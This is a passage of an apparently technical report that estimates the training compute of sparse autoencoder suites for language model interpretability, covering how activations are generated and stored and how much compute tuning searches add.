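The team's storage estimate is weak evidence of how many tokens each SAE was trained on. It generated activations during training and estimates that saving them beforehand would have required about 2 terabytes of disk. One activation vector takes 8,192 bytes, so 2 terabytes would hold activations for about 250 million tokens at one position. If every SAE was trained on that many tokens, the suite took about 2.6×10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.1% of GPT-3's compute. With Gemma Scope's token counts for narrow and wide SAEs, it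 would have taken 7.4×10²¹ FLOP, almost thirty times as much. But the 2 terabytes could also be the size of a temporary store refilled during training, so the lower figure is only a possibility.

In the same passage, He, Shu and colleagues write that a disk would have to deliver at least 500 megabytes per second to keep up with training. That is about 61,000 vectors per second. Training a narrow SAE at that rate takes about 98 trillion FLOP per second, or 31% of the peak of one A100, the Nvidia GPU they mention. A wide SAE would need more than the A100's peak, so the figure can apply only to the narrow SAEs. For those, it suggests a utilization well below the 51% that DeepMind reported.

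In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, a larger suite of 544 SAEs. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with two SAEs per layer and widths from 32,768 to 131,072. The team lists the vector length, width and number of active latents for every group of SAEs, but its account of the training gives no token count, GPU-hours or total compute.

Assuming all 544 SAEs trained on the same number of tokens, they take a combined 1.5×10¹² FLOP per token by the dense count. The 128 SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B account for 42% of this. The other language models' parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute their SAEs take. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, but its activation vectors have only 2,048 numbers, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's. An SAE of a given width therefore takes the same compute to train on either model, apart from the compute used to generate the activations.

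The Qwen Team also used the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which adds a little compute. It discarded activation vectors with extreme norms, so the language model may have processed slightly more tokens than the SAEs were trained on. Both effects matter much less than the unreported token count.

### Enough detail for an estimate, but no total

A month later, another Alibaba group published the missing input, dataset size, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group trained SAEs on three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and the paper's configuration table lists dataset sizes of 5, 7 and 9 billion, most likely in tokens.

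For Qwen3-1.7B they trained SAEs at three sites in all 28 layers, with two widths and two sparsity levels, or 336 SAEs. For Qwen3-4B, with 36 layers, they used one width and one sparsity level, which adds 108. For Qwen3-8B they have only covered nine layers of the residual stream so far. Assuming one pass over each dataset, the calculation is:

| Model | SAEs | $n$ | $d$ | Tokens | FLOP (×10²⁰) |
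|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 336 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 2,048 | 5 billion | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 108 | 16,384 | 2,560 | 7 billion | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 9 billion | 2.6 |
| Total | 453 | | | | 23.3 |

The total is 0.7% of GPT-3's training compute. The smallest language model accounts for almost three quarters of that total because the group trained four SAEs at each of the model's sites.

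He, Wang and colleagues say they used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs, but not for how long. The GPU count alone doesn't limit the total compute, but it allows a guess at the training time when combined with the FLOP estimate above. If each GPU ran at 30% of the H20's commonly quoted peak of 148 trillion FLOP per second, training the SAEs would take about 43 days, or 14,600 GPU-hours. Actual utilization could easily differ by a factor of two, and running the Qwen models would add to the time.

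The number of SAEs in a release is a poor guide to its compute. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a much smaller project, covers two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes, and two ordinary language models for comparison. Each model has 36 SAEs, from six layers and six sparsity settings, and each SAE was trained on 150 million tokens. The resource table lists file sizes instead of widths. An SAE for the Llama model takes up 512 megabytes, which matches a width of 16,384 latents if each number takes 32 bits.

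With that width, all 144 SAEs together took about 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the 2.7×10¹⁹ for the average released SAE in Gemma Scope. *DLM-Scope* also lists the hardware, from one H100 GPU for the Llama model to six for one of the diffusion models. The accompanying text mentions training time per SAE, but the table has no column for it, so the GPU counts can't be converted to GPU-hours.

Researchers have started to compare suites in tables, but these also omit compute. He, Shu and colleagues compare Llama Scope with Gemma Scope and the OpenAI and Anthropic SAEs by model, training data, site, width and activation function. Two years later, He, Wang and colleagues use nearly the same categories. Neither table has a row for tokens, FLOP or GPU-hours.

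### Papers that state the cost of a run

The most explicit figures come from Anthropic, for a relative of the SAE. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, the multi-layer design that Gemma Scope 2 also includes. To help others plan such work, they estimate what two runs on Gemma 2 would take:

- On the 2B model, 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens would take 3.8×10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 210 hours on one H100.
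- On the 9B model, 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9×10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 3,844 H100-hours.

An outsider can check these. Each latent has one encoder vector, plus one decoder vector for every layer to which it writes. In a model with $\ell$ layers it writes to $(\ell+1)/2$ of them on average, if the latents are spread evenly. With $n$ as the number of latents in all layers together, six FLOP per parameter per token gives

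$$F \approx 6\,n\,d\,T\left(1 + \frac{\ell+1}{2}\right)$$

For the 2B model, with 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, the formula gives 4.0×10²⁰. For the 9B model, with 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, it gives 7.3×10²¹. Both results are about 5% above Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic's estimates almost certainly cover only a single training run. Any substantial allowance for tuning would have pushed them well above the formula's results.

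The H100-hours reported by Ameisen and colleagues are estimates that assume 50% utilization. Dividing their FLOP totals by half of an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives almost exactly the same hours. Real runs may well be slower. The team warns that cross-layer transcoders need far more network traffic between chips than ordinary transcoders do, and advises spending more time optimising it.

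These estimates also don't show how much compute the paper's own experiments used. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents, and the largest run used about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published the model's vector length or number of layers. If Haiku had the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, purely an assumption, the largest run would have taken about 2×10²³ FLOP. That would be 30 times the larger of the two published estimates and about three times the estimate for all the released Gemma Scope runs. The team did not use software that skips inactive latents, so the dense count should be close to the arithmetic the chips performed.

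Measured GPU-hours are rarer and can be hard to interpret. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for language models, reports them for two SAEs in its appendix. The SAE for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B took about 29 hours on four A100s, or 116 GPU-hours. The one for the same layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 44 hours on eight A100s, or 352 GPU-hours. That is about three times as many, although both SAEs trained on the same 80 gigabytes of text and have 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions.

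The second SAE needs only 56% as many FLOP per token as the first under the formula, because its activation vectors have 1,536 numbers instead of 2,048 and its width is proportionally smaller. Yet it took three times as many GPU-hours. The two Qwen models are similar in size and split text in much the same way, so neither the compute needed to run them nor the number of tokens is likely to explain the difference. Less efficient use of the eight GPUs could explain it, but the appendix gives no reason and does not specify whether the hours include running the language model.

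None of the sources, including these two papers, gives the compute used for tuning runs, abandoned configurations or failed runs, so no release is marked "stated" for any of them. Some sources do mention such work. For example, Gao and colleagues list the settings they tried for their baselines and report instability at high learning rates, and He, Shu and colleagues suspect bugs in one of their comparison runs. The last column of the table marks a kind of work as "partly stated" if the source mentions it without giving its compute, and leaves out any kind that the source's account of training doesn't mention.

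| Release | Width | Tokens per SAE | Number of SAEs | Stated total | Unit | Search costs partly stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 4 to 16 billion | over 2,000 | over 20% | GPT-3's training compute | tuning |
| Gao and colleagues, largest GPT-4 SAE | 16 million | 40 billion | 1 | none | plot uses fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute | tuning, abandoned, failed |
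| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 | not stated | 3 | none | none | tuning |
| He, Shu and colleagues, Llama Scope | 32,768 and 131,072 | not stated | 256 | none | none | abandoned, failed |
| Ameisen and colleagues, estimate for Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 1 transcoder | 3.8×10²⁰ (about 210) | FLOP (H100-hours) | tuning, abandoned |
| Ameisen and colleagues, estimate for Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 1 transcoder | 6.9×10²¹ (about 3,844) | FLOP (H100-hours) | tuning, abandoned |
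| Ameisen and colleagues, largest Claude 3.5 Haiku run | 30 million | about 16 billion | 1 transcoder | none | none | tuning, abandoned |
| *DLM-Scope* | 16,384 (from file size) | 150 million | 144 | none | none | none |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 32,768 to 131,072 | not stated | 544 | none | none | none |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | 131,072 and 98,304 (from vector length) | 80 gigabytes of text | 2 | 116 and 352 | A100-hours | none |
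| He, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 5, 7 or 9 billion | 453 (from configuration table) | none | none | none |

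## The cost of generating activations

The FLOP estimates for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the other SAE suites leave out the compute for running the language model over the training text. For a single SAE, running the model can take several times as many FLOP as training the SAE. For a whole suite, it can add less than 2%, provided one pass through the model supplies the activations for every SAE. Saving the activations to disk makes it much easier to share one pass among all the SAEs.

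### Storing activations: Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma models and stored their activations before training the SAEs. They discarded the activation vectors for padding and for the markers at the start and end of a text, shuffled the rest in groups of about a million, and wrote them to hard drives in files of 10 to 20 gibibytes. The activations for eight billion tokens at every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models take up about 17 pebibytes. The 27B model, longer runs for the widest SAEs, and spare tokens bring the total to about 20 pebibytes.

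Reading the stored activations back fast enough for training is a separate problem. At the speed implied by DeepMind's published timing, one SAE on Gemma 2 9B reads 1.2 gibibytes per second, which is consistent with DeepMind's own figure of more than 1 gibibyte per second. Six SAEs with different sparsity levels would need over 7 gibibytes per second if each read the disk separately. The blog post *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes the same bottleneck at a much smaller scale. Uploading GPT-2 activations to cloud storage was faster than generating them, but training would have to read them back at close to 800 megabytes per second.

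DeepMind solved this with shared data servers. Several servers handle each combination of site and layer, and each reads its own slice of the files. A server holds a fixed number of batches in memory, sends them to any training job that requests them, and replaces the oldest with new data from disk. One disk read can therefore supply every SAE training on that site and layer.

The jobs run at different speeds because some crash or get interrupted and because wide SAEs take longer per step. Each job keeps a record of the batches it has used, and if it falls behind, the servers go through the data again, so two SAEs trained side by side may not see the same vectors in the same order. The team considered the gain in efficiency well worth this inconsistency.

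### Generating activations during training: Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues store no activations, because saved vectors would need about 4,000 times as much disk space and read speed as the text. They see saving activations as an approach for industrial labs, and note that without saving them, a single A100 GPU is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

When training uses several GPUs, each GPU holds a full copy of Llama and an activation buffer, while the SAE is split across all of them. Llama first fills the buffers, and the software shuffles their contents. Each SAE training step then draws vectors from every GPU's buffer. Once training has used half of a buffer, Llama refills it and the software shuffles it again.

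When a run alternates between generating activations and training the SAE on the same GPUs, its GPU-hours include both. The GPU-hours of a run on stored activations include only the training, so that run would appear to use less compute even if the SAEs were identical.

### FLOP per token

A forward pass through the language model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. *PULSE* (2026), a paper that uses SAEs to choose examples for prompts, gives totals of 16 billion FLOP per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.2 billion for Gemma 2 2B. Training an SAE takes about six FLOP per SAE parameter for each token. Generating activations therefore takes more FLOP than training the SAE when the SAE has less than a third as many parameters as the language model, and most published SAEs are well below that size.

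| Model | Forward pass (FLOP per token) | SAE width | SAE training (FLOP per token) | Generation divided by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6×10¹⁰ | 32,768 | 1.6×10⁹ | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6×10¹⁰ | 131,072 | 6.4×10⁹ | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8×10¹⁰ | 16,384 | 7.0×10⁸ | 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8×10¹⁰ | 131,072 | 5.6×10⁹ | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8×10¹⁰ | 1,048,576 | 4.5×10¹⁰ | 0.4 |

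A full forward pass through Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5×10²⁰ FLOP, and training one SAE of width 131,072 on the same number of tokens takes 4.5×10¹⁹. If a group ran the model just for that SAE, the $12ndT$ formula would account for less than a quarter of the total compute.

These ratios are upper limits, because generating activations for an SAE requires running the model only up to that SAE's layer. The forward pass can stop there, skipping the later layers and the final step that predicts the next token. For an SAE halfway through Llama, generation takes about 7×10⁹ FLOP per token, which is 4.3 times what training takes at the narrower width and 1.1 times at the wider one. For an SAE at the first layer, generation takes about a quarter of the FLOP needed to train the narrower SAE.

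For mixture-of-experts models, the two-FLOP rule applies only to the parameters used for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion per token, so a forward pass takes about 6.4×10¹⁰ FLOP per token, about four times as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

Chip-hours also depend on the software. The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler program would have taken close to a week on the same hardware, more than 25 times as long.

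### Using one pass for many SAEs

Sharing a pass among many SAEs changes the ratios far more than stopping it early does. Training all 256 Llama Scope SAEs takes 1.03×10¹² FLOP per token. The table below adds the compute for generating activations under three assumptions about how many passes the suite needed.

| Passes through Llama-3.1-8B | Generation (FLOP per token) | Share of SAE training |
|---|---|---|
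| One full pass for all 256 SAEs | 1.6×10¹⁰ | 1.6% |
| One pass per SAE, stopping at its layer | 1.8×10¹² | 180% |
| One full pass per SAE | 4.1×10¹² | 400% |

The range for Gemma Scope is similar. One pass over all the text takes about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.4% of the estimated compute for training the released SAEs. A separate full pass for each of the roughly 2,400 released SAEs would have taken about 2.2×10²³ FLOP, three times the training estimate.

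Ghilardi and colleagues count one activation-generating pass for the whole suite. They don't list generation and training separately, but their totals for 16 SAEs and for 6 SAEs on Pythia 1B are enough to work out both. The pass takes about 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOP, and training each SAE takes about 0.67×10¹⁸. The pass takes 2.6 times as much compute as training one SAE, but only 14% of the total for 16.

The published saving for the method, 53.7%, includes the pass that generates activations. Training 6 SAEs instead of 16 cuts SAE training compute by 62.5%, but both versions need the same pass, so the saving on total compute is smaller.

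*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generating 52,500 images with Stable Diffusion and extracting the activations took about 11 A100-hours. Training all the reported SAE configurations on those activations took about 672 A100-hours.

### When storing is cheaper than regenerating

Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They say the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure, but expect the relationship to hold in general. They compare monetary costs but don't give the prices they used.

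For one site of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for eight billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes. A full pass over the same text takes about 670 chip-hours on TPUv3 chips running at half their peak speed. Assuming disk costs $20 per terabyte per month and a chip costs $2 per hour, which is close to public cloud prices, regenerating the activations would cost roughly $1,300. Storing them would cost about $760 for 10 days and $7,600 for 100 days.

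At those prices, storing the activations for 10 days costs less than another pass, but more than half as much, and storing them for 100 days costs far more. For storage to cost a tenth as much as another pass, the price per terabyte could be at most about $3.50 a month for 10 days of storage, or 35 cents a month for 100 days. Google's own disks may be that cheap, or its models may have run well below half of peak speed. The same ratio may not hold for a group that rents its storage.

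Compression could lower the cost of storage. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) measures how much an SAE changes when it trains on compressed activations. The best 4-bit format first rescales each of the vector's $d$ coordinates to the same mean and spread, and takes about an eighth of the space of 32-bit storage. In the example above, 100 days of storage would then cost just under $1,000, less than another pass.

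The compression changes what the SAE learns. On GPT-2, an SAE retrained on the 4-bit activations recovered 38% of the original SAE's regularly active latents, compared with 23% for one retrained on the uncompressed activations with a different random seed. Without the rescaling, the 4-bit figure fell to 16%. Yeung's training runs were short, at most 328 million tokens including repeats, and the results are clear only for TopK SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, even 16-bit storage scored only slightly above a change of seed, so the test couldn't rank the formats.

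Lower precision can also speed up generation. Yeung found that GPT-2 ran 2.21 times as fast in bfloat16 as in 32-bit precision. He, Shu and colleagues used bfloat16 throughout, so their generation probably took fewer GPU-hours than it would have in 32-bit precision, although the FLOP count is the same.

### What another training run costs

DeepMind stored activations mainly so that it could vary the sparsity coefficient independently of other settings and retrain SAEs at any time. Lieberum and colleagues note that generating activations during training would be better if a group knew all its settings in advance, or if it lacked the disk space or read speed to use stored activations.

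Suppose one pass costs $A$ and one SAE training run costs $C$. With stored activations, $k$ runs on the same site cost

$$A + kC.$$

If each run generates its own activations, they cost

$$k(A + C).$$

Ten training runs of a 32,768-latent SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, using full forward passes, take 3.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per token if the activations are generated once and stored, and 1.8×10¹¹, more than five times as much, if they are regenerated for each run. Each additional run adds 1.6×10⁹ FLOP per token with stored activations and eleven times that without them.

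A group training ten SAEs can avoid repeating the language model's forward passes, without storing activations, by training all ten at once on the same stream of activations. This requires enough memory for ten SAEs. The group must also choose all ten settings beforehand, but researchers often pick the next setting after seeing the last result.

The compute used by a tuning run depends on whether the group has stored activations, as well as on the SAE. If two groups make the same tuning runs and report the compute as $12ndT$, that figure covers nearly all the compute for the group with stored activations. For the group that runs the full model each time, it covers about 9% at the narrower Llama Scope width and 29% at the wider one.

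He, Shu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They estimate that training SAEs of different widths at the same position leads to "1-2 times the redundant activation generation" compared with saving the activations. The wording is ambiguous, but with two widths per position the simplest reading is one extra pass. If every pass is a full one, that raises the compute for training both SAEs at one position by two thirds, from 2.4×10¹⁰ to 4.0×10¹⁰ FLOP per token. The estimate seems to cover only repeats at the same position. A group with enough disk space could collect activations from all 128 positions in one pass, so the redundancy across the whole suite could be much larger.

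Software can also hide the compute used to generate activations. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a library from the research group EleutherAI, recomputes activations each time a user tries different settings, which is slower than using saved activations, according to its documentation. Ghilardi and colleagues used this library, but their formula counts the generation of activations only once. Their totals give the compute that the method needs when one pass supplies every SAE, but their own experiments, which tried every possible number of layer groups, may have repeated that pass many times.

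Stored activations also let a group train on the same text more than once. Yeung saved the activations of 20 million tokens from GPT-2 and read them about 16 times in the longest runs. By the usual formulas, generating the activations took about 5×10¹⁵ FLOP, and training the SAE in one of those runs took 3.7×10¹⁶. If the run had used new text throughout, generation would have taken 8×10¹⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much as the training. The $T$ in $12ndT$ therefore includes repeats, but the compute for generation depends only on the number of tokens stored. Readers can't calculate both amounts of compute from a paper that gives only one of these token counts.

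Some training can't use stored activations. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues briefly finetuned a few SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. Each step runs the model with the SAE's reconstruction inserted and sends gradients back through the later layers. For an SAE in the middle of the model, this takes about twice as many FLOP as a plain forward pass, and every further finetuning run repeats this computation.

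## Tuning runs and whether releases count them

Once activations are stored, an extra training run takes little compute, and groups use extra runs to choose a learning rate, width, training length or sparsity level. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all mention such runs, but none of them reports how many it used to choose the settings for its released SAEs or how much compute those runs took.

### What each group tuned

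For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues describe a search over one training setting, the bandwidth of the JumpReLU threshold. Moving a latent's threshold slightly usually doesn't change the output, so the loss provides no gradient for training it. Training therefore uses a gradient estimated from activations close to the threshold, and the bandwidth determines how close they must be. A large bandwidth gives steady but biased estimates, and the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well. A very small one makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. The team chose 0.001 after "hyperparameter sweeps across multiple layers and sites". They don't report how many bandwidths, layers or runs the sweeps included, or which SAE widths they used.

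The compute for such a search depends mainly on the width. Suppose the team tried five bandwidths at three sites in three layers of Gemma 2 9B, or 45 runs. With 16,384 latents and 4 billion tokens per run, the search takes 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of the estimate for the released runs. With 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens, it takes 3%. The bandwidth affects the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so a careful comparison would repeat every run at several sparsity coefficients. Five coefficients would raise the shares to 1% and 15%. DeepMind's published total leaves slightly less than 15% for unreleased work, so it probably doesn't include all of a search that thorough on wide SAEs.

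Templeton and colleagues tuned Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet in several stages. They began with a "thorough sweep" over the numbers of latents and training steps, holding other settings fixed, to find the best combination for each compute budget. They then tried different learning rates at several budgets, found that the best rate fell roughly as a power of compute, and extrapolated to larger runs. They also tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss.

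The paper doesn't specify whether this narrow sweep used full-sized SAEs. If the team trained its widest SAE at three learning rates and kept one, the two discarded runs took twice as much compute as the published run. The sweep could then have used more compute than any other stage, even though the paper describes it most briefly.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also tuned learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to larger ones. They tried several learning-rate schedules, Adam settings, and settings for averaging weights over time, and found little benefit in most of them. They list the values they tried for competing architectures, but for their own TopK SAEs they plot some results without listing the runs.

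The Llama Scope paper describes no search for the learning rate. He, Shu and colleagues used a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁴ and 50 active latents for all 256 SAEs, and don't explain either choice. They must have made some comparisons, because they report that lowering the learning rate near the end of training helps considerably. They also plot two runs showing that an SAE converges faster if it starts with many active latents and gradually reduces them to 50.

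The two later suites partly reuse settings tuned in earlier work. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the bandwidth and learning rate of the first suite, although they changed the language model and the sparsity penalty and added a penalty on latents that activate too often. They don't report a new search. For *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's team took the weight of its auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues and doesn't give a learning rate in its account of the training.

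| Release | Tuning described | Number of runs | Size of runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | bandwidth | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | latents, steps, learning rate | not stated | several budgets, no units | not stated |
| GPT-4 SAEs | learning rate and several minor settings | not stated | "small scales" | not stated |
| Llama Scope | none for learning rate or L0 | – | – | – |
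| Gemma Scope 2 | none for learning rate or bandwidth | – | – | – |
| *Qwen-Scope* | none | – | – | – |

Groups that reuse published settings can skip the tuning runs, but someone had to do the tuning first. Anthropic published new default settings in January 2025 as a starting point for outside groups, while noting that it hadn't tested every choice extensively. *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, a project by former DeepMind researcher McGrath, aimed to find good settings in public. It asked for $10,000 to compare architectures and settings and then train SAEs for GPT-2 and larger models. It raised $4,025, enough for about 2,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. The main donor, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, said he hadn't thought hard about how much compute the search should take.

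### Published grids and discarded grids

Researchers use "sweep" for any set of runs that differ in one or two settings, whether or not they publish the resulting SAEs. Gemma Scope's runs at several sparsity coefficients count as released runs, because DeepMind published the SAEs. When a group tries five learning rates and publishes only the best SAE, the other four runs count as tuning runs.

Take a grid of five learning rates and five sparsity coefficients, all at the same width and training length. The 25 runs take the same compute whatever the group does with them, but the split changes:

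| What the group publishes | Released runs | Tuning runs | Search cost relative to released runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 SAEs | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| The five SAEs at the best learning rate | 5 | 20 | 400% |
| The single best SAE | 1 | 24 | 2,400% |

*Concepts from Representations* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, used a grid of this size for each dataset and chose the settings by reconstruction error on held-out data. If the project used one SAE per dataset, about 96% of its SAE training compute went to discarded runs.

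If DeepMind had published only one sparsity level for each combination of model, site, layer and width, 83% of the estimated compute for Gemma Scope's released runs would have counted as tuning. The "compute for released SAEs" of two suites could therefore differ sixfold solely because one released more of its runs.

The wording of a release can obscure which runs were for tuning and which were released. Google DeepMind describes the extra SAEs for four layers of each Gemma 3 model as a "larger hyperparameter sweep over widths and L0 values", but it published them, so their compute belongs to the released runs. Runs can also change category after publication, as when DeepMind removed the stray Gemma Scope SAEs with other learning rates from its repository and their compute became tuning compute.

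Some designs reduce the need for a sparsity grid. With TopK SAEs, no run misses the intended L0. McDougall and colleagues get a similar effect in JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target L0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains a single SAE to work at many values of $k$, which could replace a row of a published grid.

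### The cost of a ladder of small runs

Groups keep search costs down by tuning on small runs and extrapolating to the final one. If a group makes $m$ runs at each of several fractions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ of the final run's compute, then

$$\frac{\text{search cost}}{\text{final run}} = m\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots)$$

A ladder of five tuning runs at each of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 of the final compute budget adds 5 × 0.111, or about 56%, to that budget. Training five SAEs at full size and discarding four adds 400%. The table shows how the added compute changes with the ladder's design.

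| Search | Added to the final run |
|---|---|
| Five runs at each of 1/100 and 1/1000 | 5.5% |
| Five runs at each of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 56% |
| Ten runs at each of the same three steps | 111% |
| Five runs at each of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 | 164% |
| Five runs at each of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, then three at full size, keeping one | 256% |
| A five-by-five grid at each of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 278% |
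| Five runs at full size, keeping one | 400% |

Most of a ladder's compute goes to its largest step. In the 56% ladder, the runs at a tenth of the budget account for 50 percentage points, and all the smaller runs together account for less than six. If each step has $m$ runs, each $r$ times smaller than those in the step above, the whole ladder uses less than $m/(r-1)$ of the final run's compute, however many steps it has. The search therefore uses less compute than the final run with up to nine runs per step when $r$ is 10, but only up to three when $r$ is 4.

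The procedure that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic describe resembles two successive sweeps over a range of compute budgets, the first varying latents and steps and the second varying the learning rate. As a hypothetical example, five combinations of latents and steps at each of three budgets, followed by five learning rates at each budget, would add 111% to the compute of a single final run. A narrow sweep of three full-sized runs would add another 200%. Tuning could therefore use about as much compute as the final run or about three times as much, depending on the size of the runs in the narrow sweep.

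For SAEs trained until their error stops falling, compute falls faster than width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach that point on GPT-4 grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so the compute grows as $n^{1.65}$. An SAE with a million latents then takes about 1/97 of the compute of one with 16 million, and one with 131,072 takes about 1/3,000. Five runs at each of these smaller widths would add only about 5% to the compute of the widest run. The share would be higher for OpenAI's largest SAE, because the team stopped training it early and so used less compute than this scaling predicts.

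Many SAEs in a suite can share one tuning search. Training all of Llama Scope takes as much compute as training 160 of its wide SAEs, assuming equal token counts. The tuning ladder for one wide SAE, at 56% of that SAE's compute, would add about 0.3% to the suite's total. Training five full-sized SAEs and discarding four would add 2.5%. A suite's builders can therefore tune at full size on a few layers without adding much to the total. OpenAI and Anthropic each used most of the compute for their released SAEs on one very wide SAE, so each discarded full-sized run would add about as much compute as training that SAE did.

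These percentages cover SAE training only. If a group regenerates activations for every run, the compute saved by a smaller tuning run depends on whether it uses fewer tokens or fewer latents. For a 131,072-latent SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, training takes 6.4×10⁹ FLOP per token and a full forward pass takes 1.6×10¹⁰. A tuning run with a tenth of the tokens takes a tenth of the combined compute. A run with a tenth of the latents and the same number of tokens takes 74%, because Llama still has to process all the text. Five such runs would add about 370% to the compute of the final run, compared with 50% if only SAE training is counted.

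### What makes settings transfer

A ladder saves compute only if the best setting for a small run predicts the best setting for a large one. A search on one layer helps a suite only if the other layers behave similarly. Most releases rescale the activations to make settings more likely to transfer.

Without rescaling, the effect of the sparsity coefficient λ depends on the length of the activation vectors. If the vectors at one site are ten times as long as at another, the squared reconstruction error is 100 times as large for the same relative error. The number of active latents doesn't change with scale, so the same λ has only a hundredth of the weight relative to the error. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they divide the vectors at each site by a constant that makes their mean squared length 1. The same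 ranges of λ and the same bandwidth can then be used throughout the suite.

Published settings should be reused only with the normalization they were tuned for. Llama Scope and Anthropic scale activation vectors to an average length of about $\sqrt{d}$, instead of 1 as in Gemma Scope. For Gemma 2 9B, with $d$ = 3,584, this would make the vectors about 60 times as long. A group that used DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 with the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling would get a window about 60 times too narrow relative to the activations.

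Even after rescaling, the same sparsity coefficient λ can produce different sparsity at different sites. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024 reports results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, all normalized the same way, on small models with one or four layers. With λ = 5, L0 was 39 for the one-layer model's MLP, 70 for an MLP in the four-layer model and 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream. With λ = 2, L0 ranged from 82 to 264. A group that wants the same L0 at every site would still need extra runs or a TopK SAE.

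The best learning rate changes with the size of the run, so rescaling alone is not enough. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so it should drop by a factor of about 11 between 131,072 and 16 million latents. The best rate also depends on the training length. It was about four times smaller for SAEs trained until they stopped improving than for those trained to get the lowest error from a fixed compute budget. A rate chosen in short tuning runs could therefore be too high for a long final run. Gao and colleagues warn that their individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates.

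*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) studies a scheme that scales initial weights and learning rates so that one tuned value works at many widths. With the Adam optimiser, the scheme lowers the learning rate in proportion to $1/n$. This exponent differs from OpenAI's and would mean a drop by a factor of 128 over the same range. The proof covers linear networks, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's exponent is wrong for SAEs.

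Gemma Scope and Llama Scope each used one learning rate for all widths. By OpenAI's rule, the highest usable rate for Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs is eight times that for its widest, and for Llama Scope's narrower SAEs it is twice that for its wider ones. A constant rate can still work if it is low enough for the widest SAE, but the narrower ones may then learn more slowly than they could. The group saves compute on tuning but may have to train the released SAEs on more tokens or accept worse ones.

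*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relies on transfer even more heavily. It searched over learning rate, sparsity coefficient and width on a one-layer language model, then reused the learning rate for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, where it varied only the sparsity setting. The small model had ReLU SAEs and the larger ones had TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so the learning rate had to work across architectures as well as models. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the risks of transfer by searching over both learning rate and λ in each setting it studies, which requires a new grid every time.

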